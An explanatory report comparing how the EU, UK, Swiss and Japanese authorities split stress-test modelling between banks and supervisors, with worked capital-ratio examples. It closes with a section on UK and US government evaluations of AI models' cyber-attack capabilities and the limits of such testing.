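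The ECB's procedure partly addresses this. Under "comply or explain", a bank can keep an unusual figure if it has evidence for it, and the supervisory team can vouch for facts that no model includes. Kok and colleagues argue that relying on banks' internal models need not be harmful if an intensive review follows, and they see the discussions as a way to spread good risk management. Their results on flags fit that view, but a bank could manage its risks better and still submit whatever figure it expects the ECB to accept.

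The objection also assumes that banks' figures contain a lot of private knowledge. Many do not, judging by how few banks used statistical models for most of their corporate lending in 2025. Little information is lost when a bank with no real model of its own adopts the ECB's figure. More is lost when the bank has a good model and an unusual portfolio, but such banks should also be the best able to defend their figures.

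The published results cannot show whether the review pushes banks' figures closer together. They varied widely in 2025, so the review clearly does not make all banks look alike, but most of that variation could come from differences in their business. A better test would compare the first submissions with the final ones, to see whether banks' loss rates moved closer together and whether the final figures predicted later losses any better. The ECB has the data to do this for 2016, because Kok and colleagues used banks' figures from all three rounds, but they studied a different question.

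The ECB has also tried collecting firm-specific information without a figure for banks to converge on. In its 2026 reverse stress test, 110 banks each had to design a geopolitical scenario severe enough to cut their own CET1 ratio by 300 basis points, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test* (2026). Because the capital loss is fixed in advance, the ECB learns which events each bank thinks could do that much damage, but it cannot rank banks by how much they would lose in the same recession.

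## The EU's move of some projections from banks to supervisors

Supervisors have supplied the projections of banks' fee income since 2023, and the EBA centralised projections of interest income in 2025. If a bank would end up with the supervisor's figure after three rounds of review anyway, supplying it at the start would save both sides work. Banks still project most of their own loan losses, so the test remains mainly bank-run.

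### Complaints about the old arrangement

The European Court of Auditors reported on the 2018 stress test in 2019. It made recommendations on the EBA's resources, the division of roles, quality assurance, the method, the scenarios and the communication of results. The division of roles was awkward because the EBA published every bank's results, but the ECB and the national supervisors were fully responsible for checking them. The EBA accepted that some recommendations might require a redesign of the test, and in January 2020 it asked for comments on a proposed redesign.

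The EBA's *Discussion paper on the future changes to the EU-wide stress test* (2020) began with the problem that the test took too much work from everyone involved, mostly in designing each exercise and checking the results. Because the EBA published very detailed figures for each bank, supervisors had to check them in the same detail.

It was also unclear whether the results belonged to the banks or the supervisors. A bank submitted projections, supervisors could override them using benchmarks and challenger models, and the EBA then asked the bank to confirm the final figures. The bank didn't have to agree with those figures, and the EBA could legally publish them without the bank's consent. Investors therefore saw results that might not fully reflect the opinion of either the bank or the supervisor.

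The EBA also thought that some constraints made the results less realistic, since banks' models might have improved enough to do without them. But if it simply removed them, supervisors might have to check more, and costs would rise for both banks and supervisors.

### Two results for every bank

The EBA's answer was to split the test into two "legs", with the same scenario and the same starting figures for each bank.

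| | Supervisory leg | Bank leg |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Common rules, possibly with supervisors' models for some items | The same rules, but banks could drop some constraints |
| Checks | Supervisors could change a figure without the bank's consent | Basic checks of the starting figures only |
| Owner of the result | Supervisors | The bank |
| Main use | Setting Pillar 2 guidance | Informing investors |
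| Published detail | Capital ratios and their main drivers | Detailed figures |

Supervisors would save time because they could correct a figure without persuading the bank. The EBA thought two submissions and one round of discussion might be enough. A bank that didn't want the extra work could adopt the supervisory result as its own.

If the EBA had let banks drop the four rules on costs, cures, risk-weighted assets and client revenues, investors would have seen the invented bank report a final CET1 ratio of 16.29%, up from 14% at the start. In the supervisors' leg, they would have seen a ratio of 11.24% if supervisors had replaced the bank's PD and LGD with 4% and 40%.

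Of the 5.05-point gap, 1.98 points come from the supervisors' loan loss estimates, which the bank would not have had to explain. The other 3.07 come from the four dropped rules, and the EBA wanted banks to publish the separate effect of each. Measured one at a time, these effects are 0.90, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.60 points, which add up to 2.96. The remaining 0.11 can't be attributed to a single rule, because dropping one of them shrinks the denominator, which magnifies the gains from the other three. A real bank would have had many more differences to separate.

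The EBA warned that a bank and its supervisor might argue in public about which result was more realistic, and that the bank could blame a "supervisory black box" for any difference it couldn't explain. A bank might also publish its original submission to the supervisory leg as a third result. The saving was uncertain, because banks would still have had a strong reason to dispute the figure that set their capital guidance.

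The EBA had also considered two simpler designs. In one, supervisors and banks would have agreed on a single figure through discussion, but the EBA expected this to need even more checking. The other was a full top-down test, like the Federal Reserve's, which would probably have cost banks less. The EBA ruled it out for the near future because supervisors' models were robust enough for only some risks, and because banks would have been less involved in identifying their own risks.

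### What banks objected to

The European Banking Federation (EBF), which represents national banking associations, replied in June 2020 that the existing test was clearly better than the proposal. According to the EBF (2020), each bank would have to run three complex stress tests, one for each leg and one for its internal capital planning. Banks would also have to repeat their calculations several times to measure each source of difference, which would be harder the more supervisors relied on their own models.

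The EBF doubted that anyone would read the bank leg. It pointed out that investors in the United States look only at the Federal Reserve's result because that is the one that binds the bank. The EBA had similarly worried that banks and investors would neglect the bank leg if it had little influence on capital guidance. This is the most persuasive objection, since the main purpose of the bank leg was to inform investors.

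The EBF wanted one published figure per bank, based on the bank's internal models. The EBA would impose a few rules on all banks and extra rules on those that couldn't show that their models were good enough. Supervisors could still add to a bank's projected losses, but they would have to explain why. Such a test would keep more firm-specific detail than the current one. But supervisors would have to judge dozens of banks' models in advance, and the EBF's members had an interest in looser rules, which generally produce smaller projected losses of capital.

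The two sides also disagreed about where the costs come from. The EBA listed quality assurance among the most expensive parts of the test, while the EBF said that more intensive discussion with supervisors accounted for only a small part of banks' costs. Neither quantified these costs. Both could be right, because each bank defends only its own figures, while a supervisor such as the ECB has to review those of many banks.

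### Why the EBA went step by step

By July 2022, the EBA had dropped the two legs for the coming test and decided to move gradually to a hybrid, in which banks would still run most of the models but supervisors would project fee income (EBA, 2022). Risk.net described the banks' reaction in *Banks relieved as EBA punts on dual-track stress tests*.

The announcement gave no reason for the slow pace, but the 2020 paper suggests some. Supervisors did not have good models for every risk and had to collect more data before they could build them. The original aim of having banks run the test, which was to make them find and model their own risks, still mattered. A gradual change also meant that banks did not have to produce a second set of results, which had been their main complaint.

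The 2023 test also included 20 more banks than the previous one (EBA, 2023). Each extra bank adds figures to check, so supplying one of the larger items centrally probably helped with the workload.

### Fee income, from 2023

Banks charge fees for services such as managing investments, processing payments and arranging loans. For the 2023 test, supervisors projected each bank's net fee income with a top-down model and sent the bank the result. In the 2027 draft, banks instead receive growth rates, which the authorities calculate by adjusting the model's output with an overlay. The ECB warned in 2025 that banks' own manual adjustments may have made their results less sensitive to risk, and the authorities' overlay could have the same effect.

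Suppose the invented bank earned fees of 1 in the starting year and expects to earn 1 in each year of the scenario. It receives growth rates of −10% for the first year and zero after that. Its projected fees are then 0.9 a year, or 2.7 over three years, and its final CET1 ratio falls by 0.3 points to 12.92%.

The bank can no longer influence the growth rate, but it still supplies the starting figure. Another 0.1 of fee income in the starting year would raise its projected fees by 0.27 over the scenario. Banks therefore have a reason to make the starting year look good, but a supervisor can check past income against the accounts, which it can't do with a forecast.

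The banking industry thought the change was a step backwards. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks and other financial firms, argued in *2023 EBA stress testing methodology* that the change contradicted the EBA's 2020 aim of making the test more relevant to each bank. AFME also complained that banks were already preparing for the test and that late changes would be expensive.

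The better the supervisors' model distinguishes between kinds of fee, the less firm-specific detail the change loses. When share prices halve, a bank that manages share portfolios loses far more income than one that processes card payments. A model that used only their total fees would underestimate the fall in income at the first bank and overestimate it at the second.

But banks' own models had limited influence even before 2023. Under the rules the EBF was commenting on in 2020, a bank that modelled its fees still had to project a fall of at least 10%, so its model affected the result only when it projected a larger fall. The EBF complained that such caps gave banks little incentive to improve their models. The new approach could miss the most at banks with unusually risky fee businesses, because they would no longer report that risk.

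### Interest income, from 2025

Net interest income is the interest a bank receives minus the interest it pays. With a static balance sheet, the projection depends mainly on the interest rates on the bank's new loans and deposits. Each rate is a market rate, which comes from the scenario, plus a margin that depends on the bank and its customers.

The EBA centralised these projections for the 2025 test. Hungary's central bank, the Magyar Nemzeti Bank (2024), listed the change alongside predefined parameters for fee income and for credit losses on government debt. The consultancy PwC noted in *EBA publishes draft stress test methodology and templates for 2025* that the draft did not return to the two legs.

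The 2027 draft contains formulas for projecting the margins on new loans and new funding. Banks report the starting data for each portfolio, and can still affect the result through the accuracy of that data and the way they classify their loans and deposits. Their loan loss projections probably matter too, since a loan in default usually earns less interest. The draft also caps total interest income in the adverse scenario, so the formulas do not always determine the result.

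A single assumption about deposits can change a stress test result a lot. Suppose the invented bank has deposits of 100 and market rates rise by 2 percentage points. If the bank assumes it will pass a quarter of the rise on to depositors, it projects paying an extra 0.5 a year in interest. If the authority assumes half, the extra interest is 1 a year. Over three years the difference is 1.5, or 1.5 points of the bank's CET1 ratio. By comparison, the gap between the bank's loan loss estimates and the supervisor's was 1.98 points.

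Banks would like to assume that their depositors will accept a low rate. Some would be right, because their customers rarely move their money, and a common formula does not fully account for this. The EBA had already restricted such assumptions before 2025. The rules for the planned 2020 test barred banks from using their own models for sight deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, and capped interest income at its 2019 level. The EBF put the rules on deposits at the top of its list of constraints to relax. Banks had already lost much of their freedom, so centralising the calculation was a smaller change than it looks.

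The assumption about deposits also worked against banks in 2023, according to figures published by SUERF (2023), a European association of economists and central bankers. Rising interest rates still helped banks overall, and their net interest income in the adverse scenario came to €803 billion over three years.

Interest and fee income together came to €1,361 billion in the 2025 results, about three and a half times the credit losses. Banks formally submitted those results, but most of the income in them depended on parameters and formulas set by the authorities.

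### Losses on government debt

Since at least 2023, supervisors have also decided most of the credit losses on government debt. That year, banks had to use the ECB's probabilities of default and losses given default for a selection of countries, according to the EBA's *2023 EU-wide stress test* (2023). Banks multiply these by their own holdings. They can still influence the result through the bonds they hold, how they classify them in their accounts, and their own estimates for countries not on the list.

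Supervisors have little reason to ask each bank for its own estimate of default losses on government bonds. A bank may know its mortgage borrowers better than any supervisor does, but it rarely has private information about the Italian or German government. Government defaults are also so rare that a bank's own records are of little use. If two banks hold the same bond and report different default losses, the difference almost certainly comes from their models.

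The arrangement relies on the authorities' willingness to choose harsh figures. In 2023, banks projected losses of €11.4 billion on public-sector exposures of €2,372 billion, or about 0.5%, compared with about 1.7% on all credit exposures. A low figure is reasonable because lending to most European governments is safer than lending to companies. But an EU authority may also hesitate to assign a high default probability to an EU member state, since investors could take it as a warning. The 2011 scenario had left out a Greek default.

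### Why banks still project other loan losses

| Item | What the authorities supply | What the bank supplies | What the bank can still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee income | Growth rates | Fees in the starting year | The starting figure |
| Interest income | Market rates, margin formulas and a cap | Balances, rates and other starting data | The starting data, and probably the effect of defaults |
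| Government debt | PD and LGD for selected countries | Its holdings | Holdings, accounting classification and other countries |
| Other loans | Scenario, common rules and challenger models | Its own projections of defaults and losses | Most of the result, subject to review |

In 2020, the EBA named credit risk, interest income and fee income as areas where supervisors' models seemed feasible fairly soon. So a lack of suitable models cannot fully explain why loans to companies and households came later. The EBA has not explained the order, but it fits the information that supervisors and banks each have.

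Supervisors can check the starting figures for fee income and interest margins, and the EBA already limited what banks could project from them. Loan portfolios differ in ways that totals don't show, such as the collateral, the borrowers' incomes and how the bank treats late payers. The range of mortgage losses in Spain's 2012 test suggests how much a supervisor's average could miss. The test also gives banks more reason to improve their loan-loss models than their other models.

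This argument is weaker for loans to companies. The 2023 test was the first in which banks had to break down company loans by industry, and the EBA compared their projected losses across 15 industry groups. Differences in how many loans were already in default at the start accounted for about 55% of the variation in loss rates, while how badly the scenario hit each industry accounted for only about 6%. In several cases, the banks had used simple sensitivities instead of models.

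This is limited evidence, since there are only fifteen data points and output is a rough measure of how badly an industry would be hit. But a stress test is meant to show how losses respond to the scenario, and by this measure banks' projected losses on company loans barely responded. If that is still true, supervisors could take over these projections without losing much of banks' private knowledge. The supervisors' models would have to do better, though, and nobody has yet shown that they would.

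The choice also limits the number of scenarios. In 2020, the EBA wanted to test banks against several, but it limited its proposal to two adverse ones until supervisors had a more complete top-down framework. The 2027 test still uses one adverse scenario for the main results.

### The 2027 draft

The EBA (2026) published its draft for the 2027 test on 11 June 2026, earlier in the cycle than usual. The draft covers 63 banks and cuts the data points they have to submit by 55% from the previous test. Most of the reduction comes from reusing figures from reports that banks already send to their supervisors and deleting templates that overlap with those reports.

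The 55% does not mean that banks will do 55% less work. Some of the work may move to regular reporting, because the EBA is revising those rules to include a module for stress test data. Copying a data point from an existing report also takes much less work than producing one with a credit model, and the draft leaves that modelling with the banks. The draft adds some work too, through a separate climate risk module that does not affect the main results.

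The larger effect may be that supervisors can do more by themselves. If they already have every bank's starting figures in the same format, they can run their own models without sending out templates, and can more easily compare their results with the banks'.

The hybrid has only partly resolved the complaint about ownership. Supervisors now clearly own the assumptions behind fees, and banks own their first estimates of loan losses, but the published CET1 ratio still combines the two. The banking industry has not fully accepted the hybrid either. In *EU-wide stress test* (2023), the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) accepted that top-down constraints make results easier to compare, but insisted that the test should also give a true picture of each bank.

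The EBA's Board of Supervisors still has to settle the final method, templates and scenarios for the 2027 stress test. We found no revised version of the June draft.

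## The Bank of England, Switzerland and Japan, where banks and authorities both run models

The Bank of England is the UK's central bank and, through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), also supervises the country's banks. It can therefore write the scenario, run its own models, change the banks' figures and adjust their capital without negotiating with another authority. Switzerland and Japan divide this work between a central bank and a separate supervisor, each with its own stress test.

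### How two estimates become one result

The Bank of England has regularly tested the largest UK banks since 2014. The seven that took part in its latest full test, the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test, account for about 75% of the banking sector's lending to UK households and businesses. Under the Bank's guidance for participants, *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025), they had until 23 June to submit five-year projections.

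Banks use their own methods to turn the scenario into loan losses and risk-weighted assets. The balance sheet is dynamic, so each bank starts from its corporate plan, including any cost cuts, and adjusts it for the recession. But a bank's share of the main UK lending markets cannot fall below its end-2024 level, which stops it from improving its ratio by turning borrowers away. In the 2025 scenario, UK lending grows by more than 6.5% over the five years. If the invented bank's risk-weighted assets grew by 6.5%, from 100 to 106.5, its final CET1 ratio would fall from 13.22% to 12.41%, before counting any income or losses on the new loans.

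Bank of England staff also make their own estimates for the same scenario. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) explains that the banks' modelling gives an in-depth view of each bank, while the in-house modelling makes it easier to compare banks and keep the results consistent. Staff compare the two sets of estimates and adjust the banks' projections. The Prudential Regulation Committee, which makes the Bank of England's decisions on individual firms, approves each bank's result.

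The Bank of England describes this step as a matter of judgement, so staff do not have to average the two estimates. If a bank had good evidence on how often its borrowers default but little on how much it recovers from them, staff could accept its probability of default (PD) and replace its loss given default (LGD) with their own estimate.

The ECB also compares banks' figures with its challenger models, but it asks the bank to change its own submission. In the UK, the authority makes the change, so the published figure is more clearly the authority's own result. Outsiders still can't easily tell how much each side contributed, because the main results table shows one final ratio for each bank and leaves out what the bank submitted.

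Banks also list what they would do in the crisis, such as cutting dividends, bonuses and costs, and the Bank of England decides whether each action is realistic. The EBA instead applies a general rule to promised cost cuts. The Bank of England can more easily consider such promises one at a time because it has seven banks to review.

### The 2025 results

In the 2025 scenario, geopolitical conflict pushes up energy prices, world trade shrinks, and central banks raise interest rates to contain inflation. UK output falls by 5% and unemployment rises to 8.5%. The banks' combined CET1 ratio falls from 14.5% to 11.0% in the first year.

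| | Starting CET1 ratio | Lowest CET1 ratio | Fall, in points | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | 13.5% | 9.3% | 4.2 | 7.2% |
| HSBC | 14.9% | 11.9% | 3.0 | 5.8% |
| Lloyds | 14.2% | 10.9% | 3.3 | 5.9% |
| Nationwide | 19.5% | 14.5% | 5.0 | 6.5% |
| NatWest | 13.6% | 11.1% | 2.5 | 6.0% |
| Santander UK | 14.8% | 10.3% | 4.5 | 6.9% |
| Standard Chartered | 14.2% | 9.8% | 4.4 | 6.1% |
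| Combined | 14.5% | 11.0% | 3.5 | 6.2% |

No bank had to raise capital. Nationwide's capital ratio fell the most, but its lowest point was still higher than any other bank's. Barclays came closest to its minimum. The Bank of England normally uses a higher threshold that includes the extra buffer systemically important banks must hold. In 2025 it left the buffer out of the published comparison while it assessed the effect of an accounting change that makes banks recognise losses earlier. All seven banks would also have cleared the higher threshold.

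The low point of 11.0% includes 0.8 points from emergency actions that the Bank of England accepted. Without them, the combined ratio would have fallen to 10.2%. Loan losses lowered the ratio by 3.3 points and trading losses by 2.0, while income minus running costs raised it by 3.3.

Some of that income depends on the Bank of England's own assumptions. Partly to keep the banks' projections consistent with each other, it assumed that banks would pass on about 70% of the rise in its policy rate to savers within a year. In the later stages of the recent rise in interest rates, banks passed on 80% to 90%. The Bank of England estimates that a change of 10 percentage points in this share moves the low point of the combined ratio by about 15 basis points. If banks passed on 90%, the ratio would therefore fall to about 10.7%.

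The Bank of England also reconsidered its past judgements on credit cards and other consumer loans, and allowed lower loss rates. UK consumer credit losses over the five years came to 23.3% of balances, down from 27.2% in the 2022/23 test. At the old rate, the losses would have been about £5 billion higher than the reported £29.3 billion. The change of judgement accounts for only part of that difference, because the new scenario also had milder inflation.

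The results inform two kinds of capital buffer. The Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the financial system as a whole, sets the countercyclical buffer, an extra layer of capital for all banks that the committee can lower in a downturn. The PRA sets a buffer for each bank. Neither buffer is set by a formula like the Federal Reserve's, so a disputed adjustment to a bank's projection doesn't automatically change that bank's requirement.

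### A full test every second year

Under its 2015 framework, the Bank of England planned a full stress test every year. In November 2024 it switched to a full test every second year, starting in 2025. In the years between, it can run lighter exercises when it sees a need. These include desk-based tests (which rely mainly on its own estimates), tests of a single type of loan or business, and reviews of the stress tests that banks run for their own capital planning.

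The Bank of England runs separate exploratory exercises on risks outside the normal financial cycle, such as climate change. It usually wants banks to take part when a risk has had little previous testing. Its own models are presumably weakest for these risks, because there is little past experience to base them on. It therefore relies more on its own estimates for familiar recessions.

The main reason for the change was the burden of the test. A full test takes 11 months, and some banks said that running one every year might crowd out other work on risk. Many banks found the 11-month timetable long but thought that shortening it could make the test worse. The Bank of England calls the new timetable a material gain in efficiency and says that it supports the competitiveness of British banks.

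Its other argument is that banks now hold much more capital and that, as of 2024, no test since 2016 had required a participant to submit a plan for raising more. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Bank of England also credits its tests with helping to build up that capital, and banks that expect a full test every year have a reason to hold enough to pass it. It is too early to tell whether they will be as careful with half as many full tests.

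Cost also limits which banks take part. After 2025, the Bank of England will consider a bank for the full test if it provides more than 5% of UK lending, about £105 billion in late 2024, or if the PRA classes it as systemically important. The Bank decided against adding some medium-sized banks because the costs would be a greater burden for them than for large banks, and because its own staff would have less time for other supervision. Adding them would have widened coverage and could have improved their risk management.

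### What the 2024 test gained and lost without submissions

The Bank of England tried the lighter approach before it announced the new timetable. On 27 June 2024, it launched a desk-based test with two scenarios, one of them a severe supply shock, without asking banks for projections, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes scenarios for 2024 desk-based stress test for UK banks* (2024). In November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2024) concluded that banks could support households and businesses even in severe conditions. The Financial Policy Committee kept the countercyclical buffer at 2%.

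| | 2024 desk-based test | 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse scenarios | Two | One |
| Projections from banks | None | From all seven participants |
| Source of the results | Bank of England's estimates | Banks' projections, adjusted by the Bank of England |
| Launch to results | About five months | Just over eight months |
| Published results | For the system as a whole | For the system and each bank |
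| Main use | Countercyclical buffer and supervisors' ongoing work | Countercyclical buffer and buffers for individual banks |

The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2024) names being able to run more than one adverse scenario as a key benefit of the desk-based test. The IMF's work on the euro area showed that a recession with rising interest rates can hurt different banks from one with falling rates. The Bank of England also used the desk-based test to see how steeper falls in house prices and different assumptions about interest income would change the results. It did the same in 2025 and found that a UK house price fall 10 percentage points deeper would roughly double mortgage losses from £12.3 billion.

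A desk-based test can start as soon as the authority has data and a scenario, while a full test has to wait for the banks. This speed matters most in a crisis. The Bank of England ran a desk-based exercise in 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, when banks needed their staff elsewhere. It included a reverse stress test like the ECB's in 2026, but for the banking system as a whole.

The Bank of England says its own estimates lack the depth of the banks' projections, so it doesn't expect to publish desk-based results for individual banks. In the 2025 test, the banks' combined capital ratio fell by 3.5 percentage points, but the falls ranged from 2.5 points at NatWest to 5.0 at Nationwide, so an investor in either would have learned little from the combined figure.

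Not every top-down test involves this loss. The Federal Reserve publishes results for each bank from its own models, but it collects detailed data from banks all year and built its models for that purpose. The Bank of England can get the detail from banks' submissions in its full tests, so it has probably had less reason to do the same. It expects its models to improve as it runs more desk-based tests.

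The Bank of England can update its models by comparing its own estimates with the banks' submissions in a full test, and then use those models in years without submissions. If it stopped asking banks for projections, it would save more work but lose a regular check on its estimates. Banks would also learn less about their own risks.

The 2024 and 2025 tests both found the banking system resilient, but they used different scenarios and starting dates, so their agreement doesn't test the in-house models. Comparing the Bank of England's own estimates for the 2025 scenario with the banks' submissions and the final results would be more informative. It would show how much the submissions changed the results, and therefore roughly what the Bank of England loses in years without them.

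The Bank of England's next full *Bank Capital Stress Test* is due in 2027. In August 2026, the test's page listed only the 2025 exercise, which fits that timetable but doesn't rule out a desk-based test in 2026. The Bank has also planned an exploratory exercise that extends beyond banks to private markets, such as private equity and private credit.

### Two authorities in Switzerland and Japan

Baudino and colleagues describe how the Swiss and Japanese authorities divided the work in 2018. In Switzerland, the central bank, the Swiss National Bank, ran a top-down test of the banking system. The supervisor, FINMA, had the country's two global banks, UBS and Credit Suisse, run a bottom-up test. The central bank regularly explored about five adverse scenarios, while FINMA used the two it considered most relevant to the large banks.

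The Swiss National Bank collected detailed data from the two large banks and used ordinary banking statistics for the smaller, domestic ones. It estimated losses on most loans from past data, but modelled mortgage losses from the make-up of banks' portfolios and how those portfolios would change under stress. Smaller banks did not take part in FINMA's regular test, but FINMA examined particular risks at those banks, such as mortgages or changes in interest rates.

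Japan had a similar arrangement. The Bank of Japan ran a top-down test of the system, and the Financial Services Agency, the supervisor, used a bottom-up test to check whether individual institutions could keep operating under stress. The Bank of Japan's models included banks' effect on the wider economy. For example, if losses make banks lend less, companies invest less and more borrowers default.

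The two central banks also set the severity of their scenarios differently. The Bank of Japan followed a rule that made its scenario harsher when the economy was running above its normal level. The Swiss National Bank kept the gap between its baseline and adverse scenarios roughly constant over time. A harsher scenario in a boom encourages banks to build capital before a downturn, but it makes results harder to compare from year to year.

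### Comparing two sets of results

The Swiss National Bank shared its results for the two large banks with FINMA. In Japan, the authorities could compare some banks' own results with the Bank of Japan's. Baudino and colleagues report that authorities found such comparisons useful, but that usually only systemically important banks were covered by both their own tests and the authorities' tests. A smaller bank might have only one set of results.

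Even where a bank and an authority both produce estimates, a gap between them can have several causes. Suppose the invented bank reports a final ratio of 13.22% and the central bank estimates 10.74%, a gap of 2.48 percentage points. If 0.5 points come from other banks selling assets in a hurry and driving down prices, the bank isn't at fault for leaving that out, because nobody asked it to model those sales. The remaining 1.98 points come from different estimates of PD and LGD, and only that part is evidence about the bank's loan-loss model. If the scenarios also differ, the supervisor has to allow for that first.

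The Bank of England avoids some of this by giving its staff and the banks the same scenario. Two authorities with separate tests can examine more kinds of trouble, and neither has to accept the other's view of which scenario matters. But they duplicate some work, and the benefit depends on whether they share what they find. A Basel Committee survey cited by Baudino and colleagues found that most supervisors had no formal process for coordinating their stress tests with other authorities in their country.

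The Swiss and Japanese arrangements also avoided the public dispute that the EBA feared when it proposed two results for every bank. The Swiss National Bank didn't publish its figures, and the Bank of Japan published only totals, so outsiders could not compare an authority's result for a bank with the bank's own. This made it easier for the authorities to disagree with banks in private, but gave investors much less information than the British or American tests.

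By 2018, the Bank of Japan was publishing the parameters of many of the equations behind its stress test, seven years before the Federal Reserve published its own models in full. The Bank of Japan published its results as totals for the whole system, so each bank had less to gain from studying the equations. This is consistent with Michael Barr's argument that publishing a model becomes risky when its results are used to set capital.

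The biggest known change since 2018 is that UBS took over Credit Suisse in 2023. FINMA's test of the two global banks would now cover only one. A single submission takes less work to review, but FINMA can no longer compare it with one from a similar Swiss bank. If UBS's projected losses on a type of loan look low, FINMA has to judge them against foreign banks, UBS's past figures or the central bank's estimate. The central bank's results should therefore be a more useful check than they were in 2018, provided the two authorities still divide the work in the same way.

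## Outside bodies that run their own tests on AI models

The Bank of England can test banks because it supervises them, but outside bodies that test AI models usually need the developer's consent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the government's science department, says it studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years. But it has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

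The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, works through agreements with individual developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

### What the developers hand over

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which helps when the tester needs secret information to judge whether a model's answer is right.

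Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. A public model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done what the user asked. Removing the safeguards lets the tester measure that ability. But the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary user could get from the released product, because that depends on how well the safeguards work.

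Testing before release gives a developer time to respond to the findings, but the version tested may differ from the one released. After AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, OpenAI replied that AISI had used a pre-release version and that the released one had stricter safeguards, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reported.

### A network attack in 32 steps

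AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. It first questioned them in a chat window, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. These are easy to score, because the model either finds the text or doesn't. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

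Each challenge tests a narrow skill, but a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours.

AISI ran Mythos Preview ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, so a token limit works like a limit on effort. The model finished the attack in 3 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Counting steps lets AISI compare models that fail to finish the attack, as every model before Mythos Preview did.

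In May 2026, AISI published results for two more models, including a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Developer | Attempts that finished The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Anthropic | 6 of 10 |

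Ten attempts are too few to distinguish models of similar ability. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time. Based on these counts alone, the two Mythos Preview checkpoints could be equally good at this test. But the newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before.

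A failed test can mislead about what a model can't do. In April, the model failed on Cooling Tower, a network that simulates an industrial site, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the industrial ones. AISI therefore did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Successful test results also need careful interpretation. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the tests did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access, but could not tell how it would do against a well-defended one.

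### One test bed for several developers

AISI tests each AI model on the same network and counts the same steps, much as a top-down stress test applies the same model to every bank. If Anthropic and OpenAI had each designed their own hacking test instead, scores of 3 out of 10 on one and 6 out of 10 on the other would be almost no help in judging which company's model was the better hacker.

A government tester can compare unreleased models from different companies, which the companies can't do themselves because they don't normally give rivals early access. AISI has also compared closed models with open ones, which anyone can download. On cyber tasks, the leading open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

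To compare models over a longer period, AISI uses a set of shorter tasks, each measured by how long it would take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. From each model's successes and failures, it calculates the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes of expert time.

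In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. But AISI's task set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few timings of humans doing them, so it can barely measure the newest models.

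Testing every model on the same setup doesn't guarantee equal treatment. AISI runs the short tasks with a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. That software may suit one developer's models better than another's. AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to compare new results with old ones, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do.

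### Bringing out a model's full ability

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get the best performance out of a model. It can include better instructions or tools, more tokens or attempts, or extra training on the kind of task in the test. A weak result can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the tester didn't do enough to bring it out.

If a model needs about 4 million tokens to finish a task, it fails every time under a cap of 2.5 million, and the tester records a score of 0%. Under a cap of 5 million, it could succeed every time. GPT-5.5 showed a milder version of this in AISI's short tasks. With the cap, it solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and without the cap it also solved the sixth on every attempt. On The Last Ones, models were still improving at 100 million tokens, the most AISI tried.

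AISI could raise the cap, but the newest models would then succeed too often for it to calculate a time for them. A low cap gives a usable trend but underestimates what each model can do. The capped results are useful for tracking how fast models are improving, but a government preparing for attacks should care more about the uncapped ones.

Outsiders are more likely than developers to underestimate what a model can do. A developer has worked with the model throughout its training, can adjust it, and can keep testing for as long as it likes. An outside tester often gets a finished model through an online interface, for a limited time, and has to learn how to use it well. Developers can help by sharing what they know, as OpenAI did when it gave the tester a guide to setting up Codex, its agent software, for an evaluation in June 2026.

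For this reason, an outsider's success in getting a model to do something is stronger evidence than a failure, as long as the test was sound. But the developer's advantage helps only if the developer makes the effort, and a company that would face costly safeguards after a high score has less reason than a government to search for the model's limits.
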